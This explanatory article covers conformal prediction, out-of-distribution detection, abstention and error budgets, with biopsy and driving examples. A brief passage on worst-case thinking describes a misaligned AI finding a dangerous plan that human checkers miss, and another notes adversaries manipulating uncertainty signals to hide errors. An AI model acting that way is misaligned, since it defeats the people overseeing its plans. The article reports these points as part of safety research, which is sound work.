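# Out-of-distribution detection and abstention as a way to keep statistical guarantees valid

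## Statistical guarantees and the inputs they cover

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that differ from those used to calibrate and test a learned system. Abstention means that, for some inputs, the system refuses to answer, defers to a person or switches to a simpler fallback instead of giving its own answer. Researchers combine the two because a statistical guarantee on a learned system, such as "wrong on at most 1% of inputs", holds only for inputs like those in the sample used to establish it. On other inputs, the system still produces answers, often with no visible sign that the guarantee no longer applies.

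### What is random in a 1% promise

Suppose the maker of a classifier that labels scanned biopsies benign or cancerous promises at most 1% errors. This limits the probability of an error when both the next scan, with its true diagnosis, and the calibration set can vary. The calibration set is a collection of scans with known diagnoses that the maker kept out of training and used to set a threshold and derive the guarantee. Collecting scans in a different month would have given a different calibration set and a slightly different threshold, but the trained network stays fixed. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) also defines the probability over the calibration data and the new input together. The 1% therefore doesn't describe any one patient, whose scan the classifier labels either correctly or incorrectly.

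The calibration scans and the new scan must come from the same source, called the reference distribution. An input from that source is familiar (or in-distribution), and an input from any other source is novel (or out-of-distribution, OOD). In the simplest case, all the scans are independent draws from the reference distribution, so knowing one gives no information about the next. Statisticians call such draws independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

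A weaker condition is enough for the basic guarantee. Data are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged:

$$(Z_1,\dots,Z_n) \text{ has the same distribution as } (Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n)}) \text{ for every reordering } \sigma.$$

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a box of numbered tickets are also exchangeable, even though each draw changes the odds for the next. Scans from a hospital that replaces its scanner in June are not exchangeable, because the later scans look different and so the order carries information.

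### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that provide statistical guarantees when the data are exchangeable. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The maker guarantees the set's coverage, which is the probability that it contains the true answer, so a promise of at most 1% errors means a promise of at least 99% coverage. The procedure has three steps, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate and $n$ is the number of calibration scans.

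1. Give each calibration scan a score $S_i$ that is high when its true diagnosis looks implausible to the network, for instance one minus the probability that the network assigned to that diagnosis.
2. Sort the scores and take as threshold $\hat q$ the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ (the brackets mean rounding up).
3. For a new scan, output every diagnosis whose score is at most $\hat q$.

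The proof needs only ranks. The output contains the true diagnosis exactly when the new scan's score for that diagnosis, $S_{n+1}$, is at most $\hat q$. If the calibration scans and the new scan are exchangeable, so are their $n+1$ scores, and the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It falls at or below the threshold whenever its rank is at most $k$. Hence

$$P(\text{true diagnosis in the set}) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha .$$

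With 99 calibration scores and a 90% target, $k = 0.9 \times 100 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The new score is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions among the other 99, and 90 of these are below the threshold. Coverage is therefore exactly 90% if no two scores tie. Suppose the 90th score is 0.7. The classifier then outputs every diagnosis to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the network gives cancer 80% and the other diagnosis 20%, the classifier outputs only "cancer". If the split is 60% to 40%, it outputs both labels. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% takes at least 99 scores. With 99, $k$ is 99 and the threshold is the largest score. With 98, no finite threshold gives the guarantee, so the classifier would have to output both labels every time.

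The coverage guarantee holds regardless of the network's quality, but a bad network produces larger and less useful sets. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to prostate biopsies from a Swedish screening trial. On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, with a tolerated error rate of 0.1%, the conformal version made one error in detecting cancer, while the network alone made 14. However, the conformal version gave both labels to 175 biopsies (22%), which therefore needed a pathologist.

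### A guarantee on average and a guarantee for the data in hand

The 90% in the worked example is an average over all the calibration sets the maker might have collected, but the maker has only one. Once the threshold is set, it covers a fixed share of future familiar scans, which can be above or below 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves that, for independent draws and scores without ties, this share follows a Beta distribution (a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1) across possible calibration sets, with parameters $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ and $\alpha(n+1)$.

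For 99 calibration scores and a 90% target, the true coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. Coverage is below 90% for 46% of calibration sets and below 85% for about 6%. The standard deviation shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of scores $n$, so with 9,999 scores it is about 0.003.

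A maker can get a stronger guarantee from the same procedure by using a stricter threshold, so that coverage is at least 90% with high probability, such as 95%, over the draw of the calibration set. In the example, moving from the 90th to the 95th smallest score reduces the share of calibration sets that give less than 90% coverage from 46% to 2.5%. Average coverage rises to 95%, and the prediction sets get larger. This guarantee is more relevant to a safety claim about a particular deployed system, because a regulator or hospital depends on the one calibration set the maker actually used.

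The stronger guarantee requires independent draws, because exchangeability is not enough. If the maker draws 99 scans at random from a fixed pool of 100 for calibration and tests on the one left over, the data are exchangeable and average coverage is 90%. But once the 99 are known, so is the remaining scan, and coverage given those 99 is either 0% or 100%.

Both guarantees also average over inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which a model has memorised 90% of the cases and fails on all the others. Its coverage is 90% overall, as promised, but zero on the cases it fails on. The maker's figure stays correct as long as those cases remain a tenth of the total.

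### How deployment data depart from the reference distribution

Let $X$ be an input and $Y$ its correct answer. The reference distribution consists of $P(X)$, which describes how often each input occurs, and $P(Y \mid X)$, which describes how the answer depends on the input. Either part can change in deployment.

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, while the relation between inputs and correct answers, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. The trial behind the prostate classifier enrolled men aged 50 to 69. A hospital whose patients are mostly over 75 would send it a different mix of tissue, but the correct diagnosis for any given piece would be the same. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes to drop the condition that $P(Y \mid X)$ stays fixed, because an unmeasured factor can easily change both the inputs and their relation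 to the outcome. That is a fair description of hospitals, but the stricter definition is more useful for guarantees, because the methods that restore coverage under covariate shift by reweighting the calibration data require $P(Y \mid X)$ to stay fixed.

How often each label occurs can also change, which statisticians call label shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) lists disease prevalence among the things that commonly differ between the laboratory and the clinic. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. If a classifier covers benign cases better than malignant ones, its overall coverage falls as the proportion of malignant cases rises.

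In concept drift, the correct answer for a given input changes. If pathologists redrew the line between two grades of cancer, some scans would need a new label even though the images were the same. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when admissions shifted sharply towards higher-risk patients and disrupted the models that hospitals used to forecast patient numbers. A detector that examines only the inputs cannot detect concept drift if the distribution of inputs stays the same.

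Coverage fails most severely when an input belongs to a class for which the classifier has no label. For example, a prostate biopsy may contain a lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, while the classifier's only labels are "benign" and the grades of prostate cancer. None of the sets the classifier can output contains the right answer, so its coverage on such scans is zero at any threshold. The failure is milder when an unusual input still fits an existing label. Olsson and colleagues tested 179 biopsies of rare tissue types, including benign tissue that mimics cancer. The network alone got 25% of them wrong, compared with 2% of ordinary biopsies.

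### How much coverage a shift can cost

The usual measure of distance between two distributions in this literature is total variation distance. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the standard definition, the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one event $A$:

$$TV(P,Q) = \sup_{A}\,|P(A)-Q(A)| .$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common.

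Suppose that scans come in two recognisable types, clear and blurred. Under the reference distribution 90% are clear. The maker's threshold covers 95% of clear scans and 45% of blurred ones, which gives

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.90 .$$

Suppose the system moves to a clinic where half the scans are blurred and nothing else has changed. Coverage drops to $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.70$, so the error rate triples from 0.10 to 0.30. The total variation distance between the two populations is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, and coverage falls by this distance times the difference in coverage between the two types of scan, $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. It would fall by the full 0.4 if the classifier were perfect on one type and useless on the other, like the one Zhou and colleagues imagine.

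$TV(P,Q)$ is also the most that coverage can fall in this setting. For any score, let $f$ be the probability, over the draw of the calibration set, that the threshold is at least that score. Coverage is the average of $f$ over new inputs. Since $f$ lies between 0 and 1, its averages under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $TV(P,Q)$, as Correia and Louizos show. A guarantee of $1-\alpha$ coverage under the reference distribution therefore becomes one of at least $1-\alpha-TV(P,Q)$ in deployment.

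In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) had earlier proved a bound on the loss of coverage that makes no assumption about the joint distribution, so it also holds when the calibration data themselves drift. The bound averages, over the calibration points, the total variation distance between the original dataset and the dataset with that point and the new one swapped. This generality makes the bound looser. For the clear and blurred scans, with 99 calibration scores, their results would allow a loss of about 0.63, while the simpler argument allows 0.4.

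Both bounds are weak in practice. Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate total variation distance without the densities of both distributions, which nobody has for medical images. The distance can also be close to 1 for two sets of images that differ only in details irrelevant to the diagnosis. Barber and colleagues get a tighter bound by comparing the scores instead of the raw data. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) goes further by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities of falling below a threshold. In one of its examples, the total variation bound allows coverage to drop by 2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't drop by more than 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still yields a method with 90% coverage in the long run.

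Actual losses of coverage can still be serious. Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction on Australian electricity records stayed far below its 90% target for a substantial stretch of time. Olsson and colleagues scanned 449 slides on two machines and tested a network trained only on images from one of the machines. Error rates matched the tolerated rates on that machine's images but exceeded them at every level tried on the other machine's images. The slides were the same, so the change of scanner alone caused the excess errors.

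The proposed fix is to add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs, which the system then declines to answer. If the detector works, the guarantee has to hold only for the familiar inputs that remain.

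## The combined claim and its error budget

A detector scores each input for novelty and flags it when the score passes a threshold, after which the system abstains. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of novel inputs that it doesn't flag. The argument that a detector keeps errors bounded under shift has five premises:

1. The system gives wrong answers to at most a known, small share of familiar inputs.
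2. The detector flags few familiar inputs.
3. The detector misses few novel inputs.
4. The inputs that the detector treats as novel include those that the classifier gets wrong because of the shift.
5. Abstaining does no serious harm.

If all five hold, errors in deployment stay bounded even when the inputs change.

Conformal prediction can supply premise 1, because a detector cannot increase the number of familiar inputs that receive a wrong answer. However, the detector can raise the error rate among the inputs that are answered. Suppose the classifier gets 1% of familiar inputs wrong, and the detector flags 5% of familiar inputs, all of which the classifier would have got right. The error rate among the answered familiar inputs is then 1/95, or about 1.05%.

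Without premises 2 and 5, a system could meet any error target by flagging everything. Excessive abstention can also be deliberate. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that an adversary can manipulate a model's uncertainty signals to deny people service or hide errors while the model's accuracy stays high.

Premise 4 is needed because novelty and error are different things. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, link them through two requirements. Every input that the detector passes as familiar should lie inside the system's intended domain and inside the region where the network's predictions are certain. They would judge certainty by checking whether the network still predicts correctly on slightly altered copies of an input, since a network's own confidence can be too high. They expect learned detectors to fail on some domains.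 If a carmaker restricts a car to Munich, for example, a detector is unlikely to distinguish a street there from one in another German city.

### The error budget

Let $p$ be the share of novel inputs in the stream, $\varepsilon$ the bound on the share of familiar inputs that receive a wrong answer, $m$ the miss rate, and $e$ the error rate on the novel inputs that the detector misses. An unflagged error is either a wrong answer to a familiar input or a wrong answer to a novel input that the detector missed. Adding the two probabilities gives

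$$P(\text{unflagged error}) \;\le\; (1-p)\,\varepsilon + p\,m\,e .$$

Suppose 5% of a hospital's scans are novel, $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the miss rate is 20%, the error rate on missed scans is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. For 10,000 scans the counts are:

| | Familiar | Novel | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 475 | 400 | 875 |
| Answered | 9,025 | 100 | 9,125 |
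| Answered wrongly | 95 | 50 | 145 |

Unflagged errors are 1.45% of all scans and about 1.6% of the answered ones. Without the detector, the same error rates would produce 345 errors, so the detector prevents 200. In exchange, pathologists have to read 875 scans, more than half of which are false alarms.

Suppose premise 4 fails, and the 500 scans instead look ordinary, but their correct labels have changed through concept drift. The detector then flags only 5% of them, the same share as for any familiar scan. The system answers the other 475, and if it gets half of them wrong, the total rises to about 330 errors, or 3.3% of all scans.

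If an adversary controls the stream and sends only novel scans, $p$ is 100%. The detector flags 8,000 of 10,000 scans, and the system answers the other 2,000 and gets 1,000 wrong. Unflagged errors are now 10% of inputs and half of all answers, although the detector works as well as before.

This can also happen without an adversary. If a hospital replaces its scanner and every image from the new machine is novel, $p$ immediately rises to 100%. A clinic that used such a machine on one day in twenty, with the same number of scans each day, would average 1.45% unflagged errors, but half of its answers on those days would be wrong. An adversary can do more damage by also choosing novel inputs that the detector misses and the classifier gets wrong, which pushes both $m$ and $e$ towards 100%.

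### Can anyone fill in the numbers?

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues derive nearly the same budget in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022). An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Their example component recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany and is allowed to overlook a sign without warning at most 0.2% of the time. Showing this with 99.99% confidence on 100,000 test images of stop signs requires the component to overlook fewer than 149 of them.

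They then assume that 0.05% of uses fall outside the component's intended scope, for instance because the car has crossed into France or because Germany has changed the design of its signs. Since nobody can test the component representatively on everything outside its scope, they set its failure rate there to 100%. This lowers the acceptable failure rate within the scope from 0.2% to 0.15%.

A GPS check recovers part of the loss. If driving abroad accounts for half of the out-of-scope uses and GPS catches 99% of those, the miss rate is 50.5%, and the out-of-scope part of the budget falls from 0.05% to about 0.025%. Kläs and colleagues recommend more advanced detectors, which compare new inputs with earlier data, as a "last line of defense", but consider it questionable to include them in the calculation. They have plenty of data from inside the scope to measure such a detector's false-alarm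 rate, but no representative sample from outside it to measure the miss rate. Leaving the detector out of the calculation would raise the biopsy system's budget from 1.45% to 5.95%, because all 500 novel scans would count as errors.

Cheng and colleagues suggest a way to collect the missing sample. A carmaker could first sell its sensors as part of a driver-assistance feature, which owners would use in many conditions. A year of data from these cars would include situations outside the narrower domain in which the carmaker later allows autonomous driving. Those data would give a defensible miss rate for situations that already occur on the road, but not for new ones, such as a sign design that a government introduces the following year.

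### A ladder of standards

A guarantee on a learned system can cover one distribution, a stated class of shifts or every input. All three have the same form, in which the error rate stays below a limit $\delta$ for every distribution $Q$ in some class $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} P_Q(\text{unflagged error}) \;\le\; \delta .$$

At the lowest level, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the reference distribution. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) gives a guarantee of this type for aircraft that use cameras to land. The guarantee holds only while the deployment distribution matches the one that supplied the data, and the paper calls for techniques to detect and adapt to shifts.

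On the middle rung, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains a stated range of shifts. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses human feedback to learn a region that should contain the states in which a robot's policy fails. If the region may miss such a state with probability $\varepsilon$ under the original distribution, then after a shift of total variation distance $d$ the allowance becomes

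$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon + \frac{N}{N+1}\,(2d - d^2),$$

where $N$ is the number of data points. With 99 points and an $\varepsilon$ of 10%, a shift of only 0.05 raises the allowance to almost 20%.

On the top rung, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution. Some distributions put all their weight on a single input, so the limit must hold for each input separately. A system that always gives the same output for the same input therefore meets the limit only if it never makes an unflagged error.

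The combined claim for a detector with abstention is on the middle rung. Its class contains every stream in which at most a share $p$ of inputs are novel, provided that the novel inputs come from a source on which the miss rate is at most $m$ and the error rate on missed inputs is at most $e$. This condition is much harder to check than it looks, because $m$ and $e$ depend on how the detector and classifier perform on the new source, whereas a total variation distance depends only on the two distributions. A maker who has tested scanners from four manufacturers can state the class for those four, but would have to assume that the rates carry over to a fifth.

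### Reasons to want a middle rung

In alignment research, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made an early case for weaker conditions. Dario Amodei and colleagues borrowed the idea of a contract from software design, where it states what a component will do and under what conditions. They argued that most learned systems have an extremely brittle implicit contract, because good performance is assured only if the training and test distributions are identical, which is rare and difficult to check. They wanted models that often perform well on a new distribution and recognise when they are performing badly, with statistical assurances about how often silent failures occur. They were wary of methods that rely on covariate shift, since nobody can test that assumption without knowing the correct answers in deployment. They also acknowledged that in an emergency there may be no time to ask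 a person, which is a weakness in premise 5.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) turns a similar idea into an algorithm with formal bounds. The agent follows a default policy in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. The default policy performs well when there is no risk of catastrophe. The threshold for familiarity becomes stricter as the number of steps grows. A looser threshold would make the agent more self-sufficient but less safe.

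Safety engineers have a more practical reason to quantify errors. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) note that an autonomous vehicle's safety case applies only within its operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers have argued it is safe. Something therefore has to detect when the vehicle leaves that domain. They want developers to specify the detector's false-alarm and detection rates as numbers instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) proposes feeding error bounds for classifiers into hazard analysis. It suggests that learned components might even end up with better safety cases than traditional software, because engineers usually assign safety levels to that software without calculating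 probabilities.

*CoDANN II*, a report by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, says that performance guarantees depend on operational data being independent samples from the operational space that the designers identified. It treats novelty detection as a set of statistical tests of that assumption, which provide evidence for or against it but not a definite answer.

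There is a good argument for naming specific shifts instead of promising general robustness. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) connect specific causes of shift to specific safety problems and find that methods for one type of shift can help with the corresponding safety goal. If a manufacturer specifies "new scanners, same diagnostic criteria", a regulator can test the system under that shift.

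### Reasons to doubt that there is one

Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that use detection scores to equate familiar with safe and novel with unsafe, since a vehicle can handle an unknown situation safely. They also note that a component that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. The error budget has the same limitation because it counts every error equally. An average error rate of 1.45% could consist of harmless confusions between neighbouring cancer grades or of missed cancers.

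*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related objection to measuring risk by distance, finding no general rule that a larger shift means a larger risk of catastrophe. A change confined to rare but consequential cases can matter even when aggregate performance stays stable. A middle rung that limits the size of a shift could therefore exclude harmless changes and admit dangerous ones.

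*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show with high confidence that a system is safe, and that experimental tests alone can't do this. A miss rate measured on a few test sets is experimental evidence, so it would not meet this standard on its own.

The disagreement depends largely on where the novel inputs come from. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes situations in which something is optimising against you from those in which a process happens to produce bad outcomes. If ten people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden dangers, he expects the AI to find a plan whose danger they miss, however rare such plans are. But training isn't optimised to produce a dangerous model, so it matters how common dangerous models are among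 those it could produce. Shlegeris also gives a reason to assume the worst even when you don't expect it, which is that a method that works in the worst case also works in easier ones. Cryptographers assume for this reason that someone reads every message.

A commenter on the essay *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* agreed that a solution acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, but considered such solutions typically impossible in machine learning. That is a strong reason to accept a middle rung for wear, weather and new equipment, which don't change in response to the detector, but it doesn't justify using the same error budget against an opponent. A detector with a 20% miss rate sends four out of five images from a new scanner to a pathologist, but an opponent who can keep trying inputs needs only one to get through.

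## Abstaining while inputs stay familiar

Abstention has its strongest guarantees when every input comes from the reference distribution, with no shift and no adversary. A system still has reason to abstain in that setting because some familiar inputs are hard to classify. For example, a biopsy from the usual laboratory and scanner can show a tissue pattern that the network often mistakes for cancer. The system doesn't need a novelty detector for such cases, since it can abstain whenever the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. The main problem is choosing the threshold and working out what it guarantees.

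### Chow's rule

Chao K. Chow set out the oldest rule in a 1957 paper on machines that read printed characters. The system answers when the expected cost of an error is less than the cost of abstaining. If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs $c$, the most probable answer to an input $x$ is wrong with probability $1-\max_y P(y\mid x)$, so the system answers when

$$1-\max_y P(y\mid x) \;<\; c .$$

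If a wrong diagnosis is 20 times as bad as asking a pathologist, $c$ is 0.05 and the system answers only when its confidence is above 95%. This rule minimizes expected loss because it chooses the option with the lower expected loss for each input.

The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 100, a false diagnosis of cancer has a loss of 5, and abstaining, which sends the case to a pathologist, has a loss of 1. If the probability of cancer is $p$, the expected loss is $100p$ for answering "benign" and $5(1-p)$ for answering "cancer". The system should therefore answer "benign" when $p$ is below 1%, answer "cancer" when $p$ is above 80%, and otherwise abstain.

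Chow's rule requires the costs and the true probabilities, but a network only estimates the probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that meaningful costs are hard to set in many applications, such as an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They instead fix a tolerable error rate and try to answer as many inputs as possible without exceeding it.

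### Selective risk and the answer rate

Let $f$ be the classifier and let $g(x)$ be 1 if the system answers $x$ and 0 if it abstains. The answer rate is the share of inputs that the system answers, and the selective risk is the error rate among them:

$$\phi = P(g(X)=1), \qquad R = \frac{P(f(X)\neq Y \text{ and } g(X)=1)}{\phi}.$$

The product $\phi R$ is the share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer, which is what the error budget in the previous section counts. A system that answers 80% of inputs with a selective risk of 1% gives wrong answers to 0.8% of all inputs.

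Each threshold gives one pair of values for $\phi$ and $R$. The curve through these pairs, usually called the risk–coverage curve, shows how often the system must abstain to reach a given error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured points on this curve for two image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which are collections of photographs with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. The table gives the share of test images that each system answered under a set limit on selective risk.

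| Images and network | Limit 2% | Limit 5% | Limit 10% | Limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 84.7% | 96.0% | all | all |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 21.3% | 44.5% | 59.5% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 23.2% | 42.8% | 59.5% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 86.8% |

The CIFAR-10 network gets about 6.5% of images wrong when it answers every image, so it meets the two looser limits without abstaining. With a limit of 1%, it answered 78.6% of test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. If its confidence scores had ranked every wrong answer below every right one, abstaining on about 5.5% of images would have been enough. It had to abstain on 21.4% because many correct answers also had low confidence.

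The ranking therefore determines how useful abstention is. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores on ImageNet. The first is the network's highest output probability. The second is based on how much the output varies when the network is run several times with random parts switched off. When VGG-16 classified 60% of the images and abstained on the rest, its error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

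### Certifying a threshold

A maker can count the errors on calibration scans at any threshold, but the count gives only an estimate of the selective risk. A maker who tries many thresholds and keeps the best-looking one will also tend to pick one that did well on those scans partly by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure accounts for both problems. It takes $m$ calibration scans, a limit $r^*$ on selective risk and a tolerated probability $\delta$ that the certificate is wrong.

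1. Sort the calibration scans by confidence and take the confidence of the middle scan as the first candidate threshold.
2. Count the scans that the system would answer at this threshold, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
3. Compute an upper bound $b$ on the selective risk from $n$ and $k$.
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, try a lower threshold so that the system answers more. Otherwise try a higher one.
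5. Halve the remaining range each time, which takes $\lceil \log_2 m\rceil$ steps, and divide $\delta$ equally among the steps.

The bound in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. With an error probability $\delta'$ for one step, $b$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta' .$$

The value $b$ is the selective risk at which the probability of $k$ or fewer errors in $n$ answers is $\delta'$. At any higher risk, that probability is smaller.

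Suppose the maker tests a single threshold, chosen in advance, and the system answers 300 calibration scans without an error. The sum then has only one term, and with $\delta' = 0.05$ the equation becomes

$$(1-b)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad b = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099 .$$

The maker can therefore say with 95% confidence that the selective risk is at most about 1%. Certifying 1% requires at least 299 answers with no errors. One error among the 300 would raise the bound to 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%, even though the observed error rate would be exactly 1%. Only answered scans count towards the 300. If they came from a calibration set of 1,000, the certificate applies to a system that abstains on about 70% of its inputs.

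Searching for the threshold loosens the bound. With 1,000 calibration scans the search takes ten steps, so each step is allowed a 0.5% chance of giving a wrong bound instead of 5%. The same 300 error-free answers now certify only an error rate of at most 1.75%, and certifying 1% takes 528 error-free answers.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's published proof is a sketch with a small gap. It divides $\delta$ by the number of steps as though each step's threshold were known in advance, but each step's result determines the next threshold, and every step uses the same scans. A strict proof would have to account for every threshold the search could have reached. The gap seems to matter little in practice, because in their experiments, which allowed a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate, the test error never exceeded the certified bound by more than chance would explain.

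### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid this gap by fixing the order of the tests before looking at the calibration data. For selective classification, the procedure is:

1. List the candidate thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive.
2. At each threshold, test the hypothesis that the selective risk is above the limit $\alpha$. If the system answers $n$ calibration scans and gets $k$ wrong, the p-value is $p = P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le k)$, the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the selective risk were exactly $\alpha$.
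3. If $p \le \delta$, certify the threshold and move to the next one. Stop at the first threshold that fails.

The test uses the same binomial calculation as the bound above, since $p \le \delta$ exactly when the bound at confidence $1-\delta$ is no higher than $\alpha$. But the maker can now test hundreds of thresholds without dividing $\delta$ among them. The procedure stops at the first threshold it fails to certify, so it can certify a threshold whose true selective risk is above $\alpha$ only if it certifies the first such threshold on the list. Because the order is fixed, this is a single test, and it wrongly certifies that threshold with probability at most $\delta$.

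Suppose a maker has 1,000 calibration scans, a limit of 2% on selective risk and a $\delta$ of 5%.

| Minimum confidence | Answered | Wrong | $p$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 0 | 0.002 | certified |
| 95% | 500 | 3 | 0.010 | certified |
| 90% | 700 | 9 | 0.11 | fails |
| 80% | 800 | 9 | 0.04 | not tested |

The maker uses the 95% threshold, at which half the scans get an answer. At 90%, the observed error rate is 1.3%, but 700 answers are too few to show that the true rate is below 2%. The 80% threshold would have passed, but the guarantee against false certificates would no longer hold if the maker tested it after a failure. A maker who expects a later threshold to pass after an earlier one fails can start from several points on the list and divide $\delta$ among them.

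The alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ among all the candidates and requires much more data. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,001 candidate thresholds on ImageNet. With that many candidates and a $\delta$ of 5%, certifying a selective risk of 1% under the Bonferroni correction would take 986 error-free answers instead of 299.

The method's formal definition in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) also lets the user replace the error count with another loss function, so a hospital could count a missed cancer as 1 and a false diagnosis of cancer as 0.1. This partly answers the objection that an average error rate treats all errors alike. The binomial test doesn't apply to such losses, but Angelopoulos and colleagues give a slightly looser test for any loss between 0 and 1.

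They also used the procedure to set a novelty detector's threshold and a prediction-set threshold together. With 90% confidence, the detector had to flag at most 5% of familiar inputs, and the prediction sets for the rest had to miss the true answer at most 1% of the time. With 8,000 CIFAR-10 images for calibration, one version of the procedure broke the limits in 10% of random splits, the maximum allowed. The detector flagged more than 99% of 10,000 shrunken ImageNet images, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that rate for other novel images.

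### Answering only where every consistent rule agrees

Under stronger assumptions, a system can abstain in a way that rules out errors. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed this strategy in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), assuming that the correct rule belongs to a known class of hypotheses and that every training label is correct. The system keeps all the hypotheses that fit the training data and answers a new input only if they all give the same answer. The correct rule is always one of these hypotheses, so any unanimous answer is right.

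Suppose a disease is present exactly when some measurement is above an unknown cut-off. If the highest healthy patient in the training data measured 4.1 and the lowest sick patient measured 4.3, the cut-off must be between them. The system answers "healthy" up to 4.1 and "sick" from 4.3, and abstains in between.

The system rarely has to abstain when patients are exchangeable. With $m$ training patients, a new patient lands in the gap only if their measurement is the highest below the cut-off or the lowest above it among all $m+1$ patients. Because the new patient is equally likely to occupy any position in the order, this happens with probability at most $2/(m+1)$. With 199 training patients, the system abstains on at most 1% of new patients on average.

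With this strategy, only the answer rate depends on the reference distribution. The answers are correct for every input, including one from another hospital, as long as the same cut-off applies there. The strategy is therefore a natural starting point for guarantees about inputs from an arbitrary source. Such guarantees also need a separate analysis of how often the system would answer.

The assumptions are much harder to defend for a deep network. If the class is flexible enough to contain every possible rule, some consistent rule labels any new input "healthy" and another labels it "sick", so the system abstains on everything it hasn't already seen. If the class is too narrow, it may not contain the correct rule, and the consistent rules can all give the same wrong answer. A mislabelled patient can cause the same problem. If a sick patient who measured 4.2 is recorded as healthy, the system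 will clear everyone up to 4.2, including patients above a true cut-off of 4.15.

### How a filter spoils coverage

Certified thresholds directly bound the error rate among answered inputs. If a developer instead calibrates prediction sets on all familiar inputs and then uses a filter to decide which inputs to act on, there is no such guarantee for the inputs that pass.

Suppose 80% of inputs are of a type on which the prediction sets have 97.5% coverage, and 20% are of a type on which they have 60%. Average coverage is

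$$0.8 \times 0.975 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.90 ,$$

as promised. If a filter passes only the second type, coverage among the inputs that pass is 60%. Every input is familiar, but the filter has chosen a part of the population for which the average does not hold.

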